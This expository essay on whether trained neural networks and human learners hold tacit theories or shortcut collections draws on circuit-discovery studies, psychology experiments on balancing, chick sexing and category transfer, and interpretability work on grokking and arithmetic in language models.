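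They also repeated the search 20 times for each task. On the name task, the 20 circuits used 7,382 different connections, and only 11 appeared in all of them. Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many ways the model can do the task, not the mechanism behind it. They think we should expect this from a large network. Its output depends on a sum of many small contributions, and different sets can come to nearly the same total, much as 3 + 5 + 9 and 4 + 6 + 7 both make 17.

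This is strong evidence against a unique circuit, but weaker evidence that the circuits have nothing important in common. With everything else switched off, the 11 shared connections still pick the right name more than 90% of the time, and three of them alone pick it 86.7% of the time. Removing any one of these three from the full model makes almost no difference, but removing any two lowers its accuracy to about 31%, well below guessing. When Chen, Jin and colleagues forbade all three, they couldn't find a circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task, though they did find good ones after splitting the task in two by the order of the names. So no single connection is indispensable, but a small core does seem to matter a great deal for the task as a whole.

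The two large circuits also aren't simply backups for each other. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed just the first, more than nine-tenths of the second was still in place, but the model picked the right name only 46% of the time. So a circuit that works on its own may not be what the full model relies on.

How much the circuits overlap also depends on what they have to do. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits for the name task shared 6% of their connections when each circuit only had to choose the right name. When the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%. A narrow task allows many solutions, just as a narrow set of test cases allows many mappings.

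Other work gives mixed evidence. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that when the sentence repeats the name the model has to give, GPT-2 reuses every component of its best-known circuit for the name task and only adds some connections. But what looks like one circuit can combine two procedures. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found from an equal mixture of the name task and a sequence task worked moderately well on both, but a circuit found from the sequence task alone was worse than useless on names. How much circuits overlap also depends on the size of the parts being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that some circuits for different tasks consisted of exactly the same large components, but at the level of single neurons, no two tasks' circuits shared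 more than 12%.

These results make it hard to say that a task has a single circuit, but they don't rule out a single procedure. Two circuits with different connections could both find the repeated name and then pick the other name, just as two people can do long division with different brain cells. To test whether two circuits share a procedure, researchers would have to match both to the same algorithm and intervene on the algorithm's steps in each circuit.

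### Sound circuitry

Queloz and Beckmann take Chen, Jin and colleagues' results as a sign that the ordinary notion of understanding doesn't fit language models. People usually assume that someone's understanding of a subject has a single source behind everything they can do with it. This assumption works fairly well for people, but a language model's answer comes from many mechanisms that help, duplicate or obstruct one another. Queloz and Beckmann call this polyphony, echoing the philosopher Mikhail Bakhtin's account of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels.

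On their account, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its answer comes from sound circuitry. Circuitry is sound to the extent that its states correspond to the things that matter for the task, its steps use the way those things depend on one another, and none of this is accidental. The model must contain such circuitry, and the case must activate it, since some circuits are active only within a certain range of numbers. The model must also apply the circuitry correctly. A network trained on taxi routes sometimes failed to do this, although it contained a good map. Finally, the circuitry must control the answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe models that failed to balance brackets because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

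They use these requirements to distinguish how deep a model's understanding is from how strongly it influences the model's behaviour. Understanding is deeper when the circuitry is more accurate and general, and it has more influence when the model more reliably uses that circuitry, applies it correctly and bases its answer on it.

Suppose two programs calculate how far an object falls in a given time, and each gives the right distance for half the times entered. One uses a table with half its entries missing. The other uses a formula, but a faulty switch runs it only half the time. Their scores are the same, but someone would have to measure more falls to improve the first, and would only have to replace the switch to improve the second. It would be hard to tell the programs apart from one round of scores. A second round with the same times might help, because the table would miss the same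 entries again, while the switch might fail at different times.

Queloz and Beckmann also name two mistakes people make in looking inside a model. One is the localisation fallacy, in which a researcher finds a sound circuit that the model uses in some cases, sees that it is inactive in others, and concludes that the model doesn't understand those. The model may be using a different sound circuit there. This warning is fair, but it has limits. The name task shows that a second circuit that could produce the answer alone isn't necessarily the one producing it.

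The heuristic exclusion fallacy is to conclude that a model lacks understanding because it relies partly on a crude shortcut. Queloz and Beckmann's example is how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the sum is about 92, and another uses the last digits to determine that it ends in 5. Neither result is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than five. Whether it counts as sound therefore depends on how often the estimate is that close, and over how large a range of numbers.

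One weakness of the account is that LOOK-UP's table also corresponds to the facts about falling bodies, entry by entry, and not by accident. Queloz and Beckmann can say that its understanding is accurate but extremely shallow, but then there is no sharp line between a table and a theory. A more serious problem is that someone has to interpret the network's states before calling them sound. Queloz and Beckmann require independent support for the interpretation. Without it, one of Sutter's elaborate mappings could make almost any circuitry look sound. Their account therefore depends on some way of restricting the mappings, such as Geiger and colleagues' test of new versions of the task.

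### Fractured understanding

Freeborn also thinks networks understand to varying degrees. At one extreme, a network that has only memorised its training data understands nothing, because it hasn't compressed the data at all. At the other, a network has a compact model of what depends on what, and uses it to predict correctly under a wide range of conditions. He thinks most networks lie in between, and calls their understanding fractured. Their internal variables often don't match the natural variables of the subject. The networks don't explicitly derive complicated facts from simpler ones, and they tend to rely on many fragments that each work locally instead of the few general principles a scientist would hope for.

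For example, the network that learned the imaginary landscape can predict heights between the points it was trained on, but it has no separate parts for the hill and the crater. Someone using the formula could move or remove either one by changing a single term.

Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something has broken. They think that having many mechanisms can make a model more efficient and robust. Some of this disagreement comes from different standards, since a set of overlapping shortcuts can be very reliable and still be a poor theory. Freeborn compares networks with the ideal of a scientific theory, whereas Queloz and Beckmann want to know when to trust an answer.

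Such a set may fail Davies's test of correction. A speaker with one state for "Genf" can change the meaning of ten sentences by correcting that state. If a network has several circuits for the same task, damage to one may do little harm, but correcting one may leave the others producing the old answer. This redundancy should make the network both robust and inconsistent, which counts in favour of its reliability but against its having a single principle.

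### What would make the distinction principled

Finding some mapping under which a network matches an algorithm doesn't show that the network has a theory, since networks with random weights can pass that test. Finding a small circuit that does the task on its own doesn't show it either, because many different circuits may do it. Critics also can't show that a network has no theory just by pointing out that it uses a shortcut or fits curves.

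The distinction would be principled if researchers chose, before seeing the results, an algorithm, a rival such as a list or a set of shortcuts, and the new kinds of case on which the two disagree. They would fit a mapping for each on familiar cases only, with the same limit on complexity. Then they would intervene on the new cases and see which of the two predicted the network's answers, including its mistakes. They should also try the same kind of mapping on a network with random weights. If it did equally well there, the match would be no evidence of what the trained network had learned.

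The result would still be a matter of degree, because an algorithm might predict the network's answers for some new cases and not others. Differences of degree aren't necessarily arbitrary. Metals conduct electricity better than plastics, which is a good reason to choose copper for a wire even without a sharp boundary between conductors and insulators. But the claim that a network has a theory of addition is incomplete until someone specifies for which numbers, in what wording, and how often the theory determines the answer.

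## How theory and intuition come apart in human learners

Psychologists have looked for tasks on which someone with a theory should behave differently from someone who relies on feel or memory, either by making different mistakes or by handling new cases differently. They study behavior because they can't swap the states of a person's neurons one at a time to find out which algorithm she uses.

### Children balancing blocks

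In the 1970s study *If you want to get ahead, get a theory*, Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder asked 67 children aged about four and a half to nine and a half to balance blocks across a narrow metal bar. Some blocks were uniform and balanced at the middle. Others balanced nearer one end because it was weighted, either with an obvious extra piece or with metal hidden inside.

The youngest children did rather well. They put a block on the bar, felt which way it was tipping and pushed it until it stayed. But they treated each block as a new problem. Somewhat older children, mostly around six, put every block on the bar at its middle, so the uniform blocks stayed up and the weighted ones fell. Many of these children put a fallen block back at the middle, more carefully than before, and when it fell again they decided it couldn't be balanced. Yet they could balance the same blocks by feel if they closed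 their eyes. By about eight, most children thought about how the weight was distributed before they placed a block, and they succeeded with both kinds.

A block balances where the turning effects on the two sides are equal. Suppose a uniform block is 30 cm long and weighs 200 g, and has a 100 g piece of metal at its right-hand end. It balances 20 cm from the left. The block's own weight acts at its middle, 5 cm to the left of that point, and the metal acts 10 cm to the right, so the two sides cancel:

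200 × 5 = 100 × 10

Without the metal, the same reasoning gives 15 cm, the middle of the block. The six-year-olds' theory is therefore correct for blocks without metal, and the older children's theory includes it as a special case.

The six-year-olds scored lower than the youngest children on the weighted blocks, but unlike them, they could predict where a uniform block would balance before touching it, whatever its length or material. Their mistakes also came from a single belief, so a child who learned that weight matters could correct them all at once, whereas a four-year-old has no such belief to correct. The two speakers of the toy language differ in a similar way, since one has a single state underlying ten sentences and the other has ten states.

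Strevens would deny that the six-year-olds understand the weighted blocks, because their theory of how those blocks balance is false. By Ryle's standard they do worse than the youngest children, who notice when a block is tipping and correct it. The six-year-olds seem to understand uniform blocks a little and weighted blocks not at all, while the youngest can balance both kinds but have little understanding of either. The result favours the view that internal structure matters, because the score alone ranks the children by something other than understanding. Dr Benchmark could reply that they would have ranked differently on a test that asked for predictions first.

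Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder had to infer the theory from what the children did, and "try the middle" might have been only a habit. But the children should have dropped a mere habit when the blocks kept falling, and instead they concluded that something was wrong with the blocks. A more serious doubt is whether the pattern is typical. Karmiloff-Smith later made it part of a general account of development, in which children who can already do something reliably go on to redescribe their knowledge in more explicit forms. Krist, Horz and Schönfeld returned to block balancing in 2005 and found no evidence for this account. The dip in success may therefore not be a regular stage of growing up, but even a few children who go through it are enough to show that having a theory is different from getting the right result.

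### A minute's instruction in sexing chicks

Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that expert chicken-sexers claim to have no idea, in many cases, how they decide. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out how one expert decides by watching and interviewing Heimer Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks in 50 years. A sexer gently presses open the chick's vent and spends about half a second looking at a bead the size of a pinhead. Carlson circled the important area on 18 pictures. Biederman and Shiffrar compared the circled areas and saw that the bead bulged outwards in males and was flat or concave in females. When they drew this contrast for Carlson, he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

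They then showed the pictures to 36 students and academics who knew nothing about chicks. About half of these novices spent a minute reading instructions on where to look and what to look for. The instructions described males as round, like a ball or a watermelon, and females as flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. These novices' accuracy rose from 60.5% before reading the instructions to 84% afterward. Five professionals, with an average of 24 years in the job, scored 72%. Novices who saw the pictures again without reading the instructions went from 59% to 54%, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. The article gives the size of this comparison group as half of the 36 in one place and as 16 people in another.

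Which pictures people got wrong is more informative than their overall scores. Before reading the sheet, novices tended to find different pictures hard than the professionals did. The correlation between the two groups' accuracy on each picture was only 0.21, where 1 would mean that their accuracy rose and fell together perfectly. After the novices read the sheet, the correlation was 0.82, higher than the 0.57 that Biederman and Shiffrar found between two randomly chosen groups of the professionals. The 0.57 is a rough estimate because there were only five professionals.

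The instruction did not make the novices professional chick sexers. They matched the professionals on a test that left out much of what professionals can do. The professionals reported a best accuracy at work of 99.4%, sorting around 960 chicks an hour. The test pictures came from a collection of rare and difficult types. After adjusting for how common each type is, Biederman and Shiffrar estimated an accuracy of 84% for the professionals and 90% for the instructed novices. They suspect that most of the remaining gap between the professionals' scores on the test and at work comes from using pictures. With a live chick, a sexer can vary the pressure and watch the bead change shape. All five professionals got the same female wrong because the angle of the picture made her bead appear to bulge.

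The rule on the sheet also covers only part of what the professional sexers know. They said that they looked at the bead but also matched chicks to "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. The professionals estimated that they had reached 95% accuracy in less than three months but had needed over three years to reach their best. They spent the extra years learning rare types, which matter because mistakes are expensive. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each error. On a thousand chicks, a sexer would lose $8 at 95% accuracy and make $7.84 at 99.4%. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers use the bead's shape for most chicks and remembered types for the rest, which would make their knowledge a short rule with a long list of exceptions.

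This supports Ryle's view that an outsider can explain in principle why a skilled person succeeds, and it weakens Polanyi's claim that tacit knowledge can't be put into words. It doesn't prove that the sexers were using the rule, since someone who compared each picture with remembered chicks would also go wrong when a bead looked unusual. It also doesn't show that anyone understood why the answers were right. The novices could state a rule after a minute, but knew no more than before about why male beads bulge. Aristotle would still have counted their knowledge as experience, even though they got it from someone else.

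### Rules that transfer and skills that don't

Researchers can't design chicks to suit an experiment, so the psychologist F. Gregory Ashby and his colleagues have used artificial categories to compare learners who have a rule with learners who don't. In a typical experiment, each picture is a disc with stripes across it, and only the number of stripes and their tilt matter. The learner assigns each disc to category A or category B and is then told whether she was right.

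In the rule-based version, a single feature decides the category. With tilt and number of stripes each scored from 0 to 100, a disc might belong to A if its tilt is below 50, however many stripes it has. In the cue-integration version, which psychologists call "information-integration", both features count, and a disc might belong to A if its stripe score is higher than its tilt score. This comparison is easy to write down using scores, but people see stripes and angles, which have no common unit, so it rarely occurs to anyone that a disc is in A because it is "more striped than tilted".

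As *Categorization*, a review of research on animals, explains, each version is the other turned through 45°, which makes them equally hard in one respect. The positions in one such design were:

| Version | Category | Training discs (tilt, stripes) | New discs (tilt, stripes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | A | 36, 23 | 36, 78 |
| Rule-based | B | 64, 23 | 64, 78 |
| Cue-integration | A | 21, 40 | 60, 79 |
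| Cue-integration | B | 40, 21 | 79, 60 |

These are averages, and individual discs are scattered around them. In both versions the centres of the two training categories are about 27 units apart. The new discs look different from the training discs, but the original rule still sorts them correctly.

Casale, Roeder and Ashby ran three experiments of this kind on people (*Analogical transfer in perceptual categorization*, 2012). Those who had learned the rule-based version sorted the new discs almost as well as the old ones. Those who had learned the cue-integration version showed no sign of transferring what they had learned to the new discs. In the third experiment people got no feedback on the new discs, so the rule learners can't have learned the right answers during the test.

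Casale and colleagues had predicted this result from a theory called COVIS, on which people have two systems for learning categories. One tries out rules that are easy to state. The other gradually links small regions of the space of possible discs to a response. Someone who has only learned that discs near (21, 40) are As has no basis for classifying one at (60, 79). LOOK-UP has much the same problem when somebody takes it to the Moon. People also seem to learn the rule-based version as the theory describes. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* shows that their accuracy jumps when they discover the rule and then stays high.

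The experiments are the clearest evidence in humans that two people can both learn to sort the cases they practised on, yet differ in what they can do next. Dr Decode would say that they had learned different things all along. But it isn't obvious that the difference is whether they can state a rule.

### What else could explain the difference

Qadri, Ashby and colleagues (2019), in *Testing analogical rule transfer in pigeons (Columba livia)*, gave the task to eight pigeons, using the positions in the table or rotated versions of them. Seven learned it. On the new discs, the three birds with the rule-based version scored 64%, 64% and 81%, while the four with the cue-integration version scored between 32% and 47%. Guessing would give 50%. Every answer on the new discs earned food, so the birds couldn't tell from the rewards which answers were right. The pattern resembles the human one, although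 the transfer was weaker and pigeons presumably can't state a rule.

The geometry suggests why a learner may not need a rule. In both versions, the centre of the new As is 55 units from the old As and 61 from the old Bs, so a learner who judged only by overall resemblance would do equally well on both. But if a learner in the rule-based version has come to ignore the number of stripes, the new As are 0 units from the old As and 27 from the old Bs, and the new discs look to her much like the old ones. A learner in the cue-integration version can't ignore either feature. Memory for examples, together with selective attention, could therefore produce near-perfect transfer in one version and none in the other.

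Further experiments led Qadri and colleagues to a similar view, that the pigeons relied on separate features and learned associations. People may still do something more, since they learn the rule-based version faster than the other, whereas the pigeons spent about 30 sessions on each. Macaques fall somewhere in between. Like people, they learn the rule-based version faster, but in one experiment they failed to transfer what they had learned to new cases when they weren't rewarded for right answers.

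People can isolate a feature even when it is unfamiliar. Soto and Ashby (2019), in *Novel representations that support rule-based categorization are acquired on-the-fly during category learning*, trained 172 students on artificial faces. They made the faces by blending pairs of strangers' faces in steps, so one feature might be how far a face had moved from one man's towards another's. Students new to such a feature showed about as much transfer as students who had already spent three sessions learning it, and about as much as others who sorted faces by gender or emotion. This surprised Soto and Ashby, who had expected the unfamiliar feature to support transfer only after the three sessions. Students who had to combine gender with emotion transferred less, although both features have names. A student could perhaps describe the unfamiliar feature by saying which man the face resembled, but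 it is not a clear example of a rule that can be put into words. Separating the relevant feature from the rest seems to matter more than having a word for it.

Rules don't always transfer to new kinds of stimuli, either. Edmunds, Inkster and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of cross-modality analogical transfer in perceptual categorization*, tested 117 students. Some learned to sort boxes by the length and height of a line inside, then sorted tones by duration and pitch. In one condition the rule was something like "A if the line is short and high, otherwise B". The same rule applied to the tones, with duration in place of length and pitch in place of height. Students who had trained on the boxes did no better with the tones than students who had never seen the boxes, whether they had learned this rule or a cue-integration version.

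Edmunds and colleagues used a two-part rule and asked students to generalise much further than Casale's experiments did, so this isn't a failed replication. A student might have learned the rule without realising that it applied to the tones. The experiment also gives reason for caution about all this research, because a person can get about 75% on a typical cue-integration task by using only one of the two features. A fairly good score therefore doesn't show that she has integrated them.

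The way people learn also affects what they carry over to new tasks. Kattner, Cox and Green (2016), in *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task*, taught people four categories. Some practised telling particular pairs apart, and others practised naming the category of each item. Everyone then had to distinguish two categories they had never compared directly. As predicted, the people who practised with particular pairs learned more narrowly, even though rules were available to both groups.

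The same training can also leave one person with a rule and another with a set of remembered examples. *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences* describes an experiment by Goldwater and colleagues in which people could sort patterns by colour or by a spatial relation among the parts. A separate task had shown who tended to look for rules and who tended to remember examples. The rule learners found the relation when three-quarters of consecutive patterns came from the same category, but relied on colour when only a quarter did. The example learners relied on colour in both conditions.

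Together, these experiments favour the view that internal structure determines what a solver can do in new cases. They give less support to the view that the solver must be able to state that structure. They do not bear directly on understanding why, since steep stripes go with category B only because the experimenter chose that pairing.

### Artificial grammars

The American psychologist Arthur Reber thought that people could learn abstract rules without being able to state them. Such knowledge would amount to a tacit theory in a fairly strong sense. In *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars* (1967), he had people memorise strings of letters that looked arbitrary but followed a small set of rules. He then told them that the rules existed and asked them to judge whether new strings followed them. They got about 79% right, although they could say little about the rules.

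Researchers have since disagreed about what Reber's participants had learned. A much simpler grammar shows the problem, one in which every string consists of T, then one or more S's, then X and a final S. Someone who has memorised TSXS and TSSXS will probably accept TSSSXS, which is correct, but she might do so only because she has seen all its pairs of letters before (TS, SS, SX and XS). TSXSXS would be a better test because it breaks the rule, which allows only one X, but contains no unfamiliar pairs. Someone who has learned the rule should reject it, while someone who relies on pairs should accept it.

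In 1990, Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau tested the simpler explanation by having some people study only a list of letter pairs. These people judged new strings nearly as well as people who had studied whole strings. In 1984, Don Dulany and colleagues had asked people to mark the letters that made each string acceptable or not, and found that the marks could account for most of their success in judging the strings. On this reading, the learners had a collection of heuristics and could report many of them if asked in the right way.

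Reber's best reply came from experiments in which he changed the letters. If M replaces T, R replaces S and W replaces X, TSSXS becomes MRRWR. None of the old letter pairs remain, but people who had learned the original strings still did better than chance with the new ones. This transfer could reflect knowledge of an abstract rule. Lee Brooks and John Vokey pointed out in 1991 that a learner could also recognise MRRWR by analogy with a single remembered string, because it has the same pattern of repetitions as TSSXS. Their results suggested that such analogies account for much of the transfer. In 1995 Gerry Altmann, Zoltán Dienes and Alastair Goode found some transfer between letters and musical tones, which makes it harder to generalise from the complete failure in Edmunds's experiment.

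Remembered letter fragments and analogies to studied strings seem to explain most of Reber's original result, so it is weak evidence that learners have a tacit theory of the grammar. Transfer to new letters requires knowledge more abstract than the letters themselves, but that knowledge might be only a pattern of repeats, which covers just some of the grammar's strings. This fits the view that structure comes in degrees better than it fits Reber's view or his critics'.

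### When expert intuition is reliable

People often have to decide whether to trust an expert's judgement without knowing what lies behind it. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition when he wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) with Gary Klein, who had mostly studied experts who got things right. They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with regular cues to what is going on, and enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues.

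Chicken-sexing meets both conditions, since sexers could settle a disagreement on the spot by cutting the bird open. Picking shares doesn't meet the first, because any useful public information should already have affected the price. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid and confirmed them by feeling the patients' tongues. He was often right, but only because he didn't wash his hands between patients and was infecting them. A mistaken intuition can feel the same as a correct one, so feeling confident doesn't remove the need to check these conditions.

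Kahneman and Klein accept Herbert Simon's definition of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue gives the expert access to an answer stored in memory. Klein's own study of fire commanders found a second step. A commander usually thought of a single plan, because the situation resembled others he knew. He then imagined carrying it out in the building in front of him, and changed or dropped it if he foresaw a problem. Recognition alone sounds like a look-up table, and would support the suspicion that Dreyfus's experts don't understand much, but imagining the plan requires some model of how fires and buildings behave, which Dellsén would count towards understanding.

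Experts can often explain more of what they know with help. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could spot dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and drew up a list of the cues they had used. Some of these cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. New nurses then learned the cues in a training programme. As with the chicks, the experts' inability to explain their skill when asked was poor evidence that nobody could explain it.

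Sometimes a short formula does better than the expert it describes. Kahneman and Klein report that Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from the results of a personality test whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The sample included 861 patients, and the test had 11 scales. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weights that best predicted that clinician's own judgements, in a formula of the form

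judgement = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₁x₁₁ + constant

where each x is a score on one scale and each w is its weight. He didn't fit the formula to the correct diagnoses, yet on new patients it was almost always more accurate than the clinician. The reason is that people judge the same case differently on different days, while a formula doesn't. This makes it hard to credit these clinicians with a deep tacit theory of their patients. If they had one, it added less to their accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

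Reliable intuition also tends to cover only some parts of a job. An auditor may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. They consider the ability to notice unusual cases one mark of a real expert. EQUATION can't recognize that a dropped feather is an unusual case.

An explanation can help people in situations too unfamiliar for practice alone to prepare them. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper where something has damaged the heat shielding around the structural supports. Few commanders, if any, will have fought enough fires like that to recognise the danger. But someone who knew that steel loses roughly half its strength by about 600°C could infer that the building might collapse, even if they had never seen one fall.

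## What has been found inside trained networks

Psychologists have to infer a child's theory of balance from what she does with the blocks, but researchers who study a neural network can read every weight and change any internal state while it runs. They have learned a lot this way about how networks do arithmetic, because the right answers are certain and there are several well-known ways of getting them.

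### Memorising first

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on examples that followed a simple mathematical rule. Some networks learned all their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, their accuracy on new examples sometimes rose to perfect. According to Queloz and Beckmann, this was discovered because a researcher left a network training while on holiday. Power and colleagues called the effect "grokking", and found that networks with fewer examples needed more training to reach it.

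One such rule is modular addition, in which the numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, called the modulus. On a clock, for example, seven hours after eight o'clock is three o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small network performed this addition with a modulus of 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) pairs of numbers from 0 to 112. After about 1,400 passes through the training pairs, it had memorised them. It got almost none of the other pairs right until about 10,000 passes, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

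The network scored perfectly on the training pairs both before and after this change, so that score couldn't reveal the change. The network was much like LOOK-UP at 1,400 passes, but much more like EQUATION by the end of training.

### Adding by turning

The network had learned to add numbers by adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. This method needs no separate step for starting again after 12, because a full turn brings the hand back to the same place.

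The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of the tip of the hand. It then combines two angles, a and b, using the formulas

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

The cosines of 240° and 210° are −0.5 and −0.87, and their sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The formulas give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which are the coordinates of the tip of a hand pointing to 90°.

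Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. On the clock, 3 is the correct answer and scores 1; its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With a modulus of 113, neighbouring numbers are only 3.2° apart, so the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, just 0.002 below the right answer. The network turns scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials, so this gap would make the right answer only about 0.2% more probable than its neighbours. Multiplying all the scores by a large number would widen the gap, but that takes large weights, which the training procedure penalised.

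The network uses several circles. On one of them, adding 1 moves the hand 14 places out of 113. An answer that is 8 too high is then 112 places ahead of the right one, or one place behind it, so it scores 0.998. On another circle, adding 1 moves the hand 35 places. The same wrong answer is now almost opposite the right one and scores −0.990. When the network adds the two scores, the right answer gets 2 and the wrong one gets 0.008. This network has five circles, with steps of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

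### Testing the account by intervention

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by changing the network. When they removed the part of its internal activity that carried the five circles, the network did worse than guessing. Removing the rest of that activity instead halved its loss on the sums. They also replaced the activity of 433 of the network's 512 main units with values calculated from simple formulas of sines and cosines, and its accuracy didn't change.

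This is good evidence of a tacit theory in Davies's sense, because the same few circles contribute to all 12,769 answers. The mapping from the network to the algorithm is also simple. Sutter and colleagues could match almost any algorithm to a network with a very complicated mapping, but a mapping made of sines and cosines has little of that flexibility.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked the circles during training. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network's accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed, but the circles were already forming. The sudden improvement came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. The penalty on large weights seems to have driven both changes, since the circles needed smaller weights than the memorised answers did. Without this penalty or something similar, the network never got beyond memorising.

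So for thousands of passes the network contained much of a theory that an ordinary test of its answers would have missed. This supports Dr Decode's view, but Dr Benchmark could reply that a theory which doesn't yet affect the answers is hardly understanding. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its influence on behaviour, which seems the best way to describe this stage, when the influence lagged behind the depth.

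The theory also covers a very small subject. The network can't take the number 113 as an input, or any signal that the modulus has changed to 100, so Woodward's questions about changed conditions mostly can't arise. The unseen pairs were new combinations of familiar numbers, like the new sentences in Evans's toy language. Turning round a circle gives the right answers because it has the same structure as modular addition, but nothing in the experiments suggests that the network represents that fact.

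### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks seem to do the same task differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the method above the Clock, and reports that networks built much like Nanda's often use another method, the Pizza. The Pizza method finds the point halfway between the tips of the two hands. For 8 and 7, this point lies in the direction of 225°. Doubling that angle gives 450°, which is the same direction as 90°, so the answer is again 3. For 9 and 6, the halfway point lies in the same direction but closer to the centre.

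For two numbers on exactly opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7, the halfway point is at the centre and has no direction. A Pizza network must therefore use other circles for pairs that are nearly opposite on one of them. The researchers varied the size of the networks and the strength of attention, a component that moves information between positions in the input. As they did so, the networks switched sharply from one method to the other. Many networks used several imperfect versions of the Pizza method at once.

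In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues deny that there are two algorithms. They studied all the units behind each circle as a group in hundreds of circuits, and concluded that the groups have equivalent shapes in both kinds of network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) is another search for one abstract algorithm behind the different circuits.

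Both sides could be right, because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. Multiplying sines and cosines is a different operation from finding a halfway point, but either way the network puts numbers on several circles and combines the results. The more abstract description is enough to decide whether the network has a list or a theory. The details matter for predicting its mistakes, since only the Pizza should have particular trouble with nearly opposite numbers.

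### A bag of heuristics

These networks were trained only on modular addition. Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and what they learn looks messier. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models, the largest with 70 billion weights, using questions such as "226 − 68 =". To find which components mattered, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on another question, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted from 158, the answer to the first question, towards 38, the answer to the second.

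In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, the circuit they found accounted for 96% of the model's performance. They measured this by how highly the model scored the right answer when they held everything outside the circuit at its average activity. They used only questions the model had answered correctly, so the 96% figure doesn't cover the ones it got wrong.

Inside the circuit, about 200 units in each later layer were enough for each operation. Many respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One unit is strongly active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues sorted the 3,200 most important units for each operation into types like these, and 91% fitted at least one. The standard was fairly loose,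 because a unit could qualify if 60% of the questions that most activated it fitted the pattern.

Such units could together produce an exact answer. Each adds a little to the scores of the numbers that fit its pattern, without ruling out the others, and the network gives the number with the highest total. Suppose one unit favours results from 150 to 180, another favours even numbers, and a third favours numbers ending in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three. A fourth unit that favours results from 140 to 160 would put 158 ahead.

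Switching off all the units of one type lowered accuracy on questions that fitted that type by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and had less effect on other questions. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memory of past sums. On average, more units applied to the questions the model got wrong than to those it got right, but together they raised the score of the right answer less. Some units also failed to respond to questions that fitted their pattern.

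### One adder for sums and calendars

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of that model, on ordinary sums and on questions such as "what month is six months after August?", along with similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. They found a tidier method. To add months, the model turns the month into a number, does an ordinary sum, and turns the result back into a month. Earlier research had shown that the model represents the months on a circle with twelve places, but it does not add them by turning this circle, the way Nanda's network would.

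For "eight months after June", the sum is 6 + 8 = 14, because June is the sixth month. The model represents 14 as a position on each of several circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. On the circle of 20, each step is 18°, so 6 is at 108° and 8 is at 144°. Adding these angles gives 252°, the position of 14. On the circle of 5, 14 has the same position as 4, 9 and 19. The circle of 2 separates it from 9 and 19, which are odd, and the circle of 20 separates it from 4. Later layers then turn 14 into February.

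Feucht and colleagues confirmed this by copying internal states between questions. When they copied the relevant state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model was likely to answer 14. Across many such tests, it never answered with a month, and it gave the predicted number more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. When they copied the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February.

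The numbers 14 and 114 have the same position on all six circles, because 100 is a multiple of each circle's period (the periods range from 2 to 100). Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds when it adds months because the task never requires them. A mistake of exactly 100 would be hard to explain if the model had memorised that six months after August is February.

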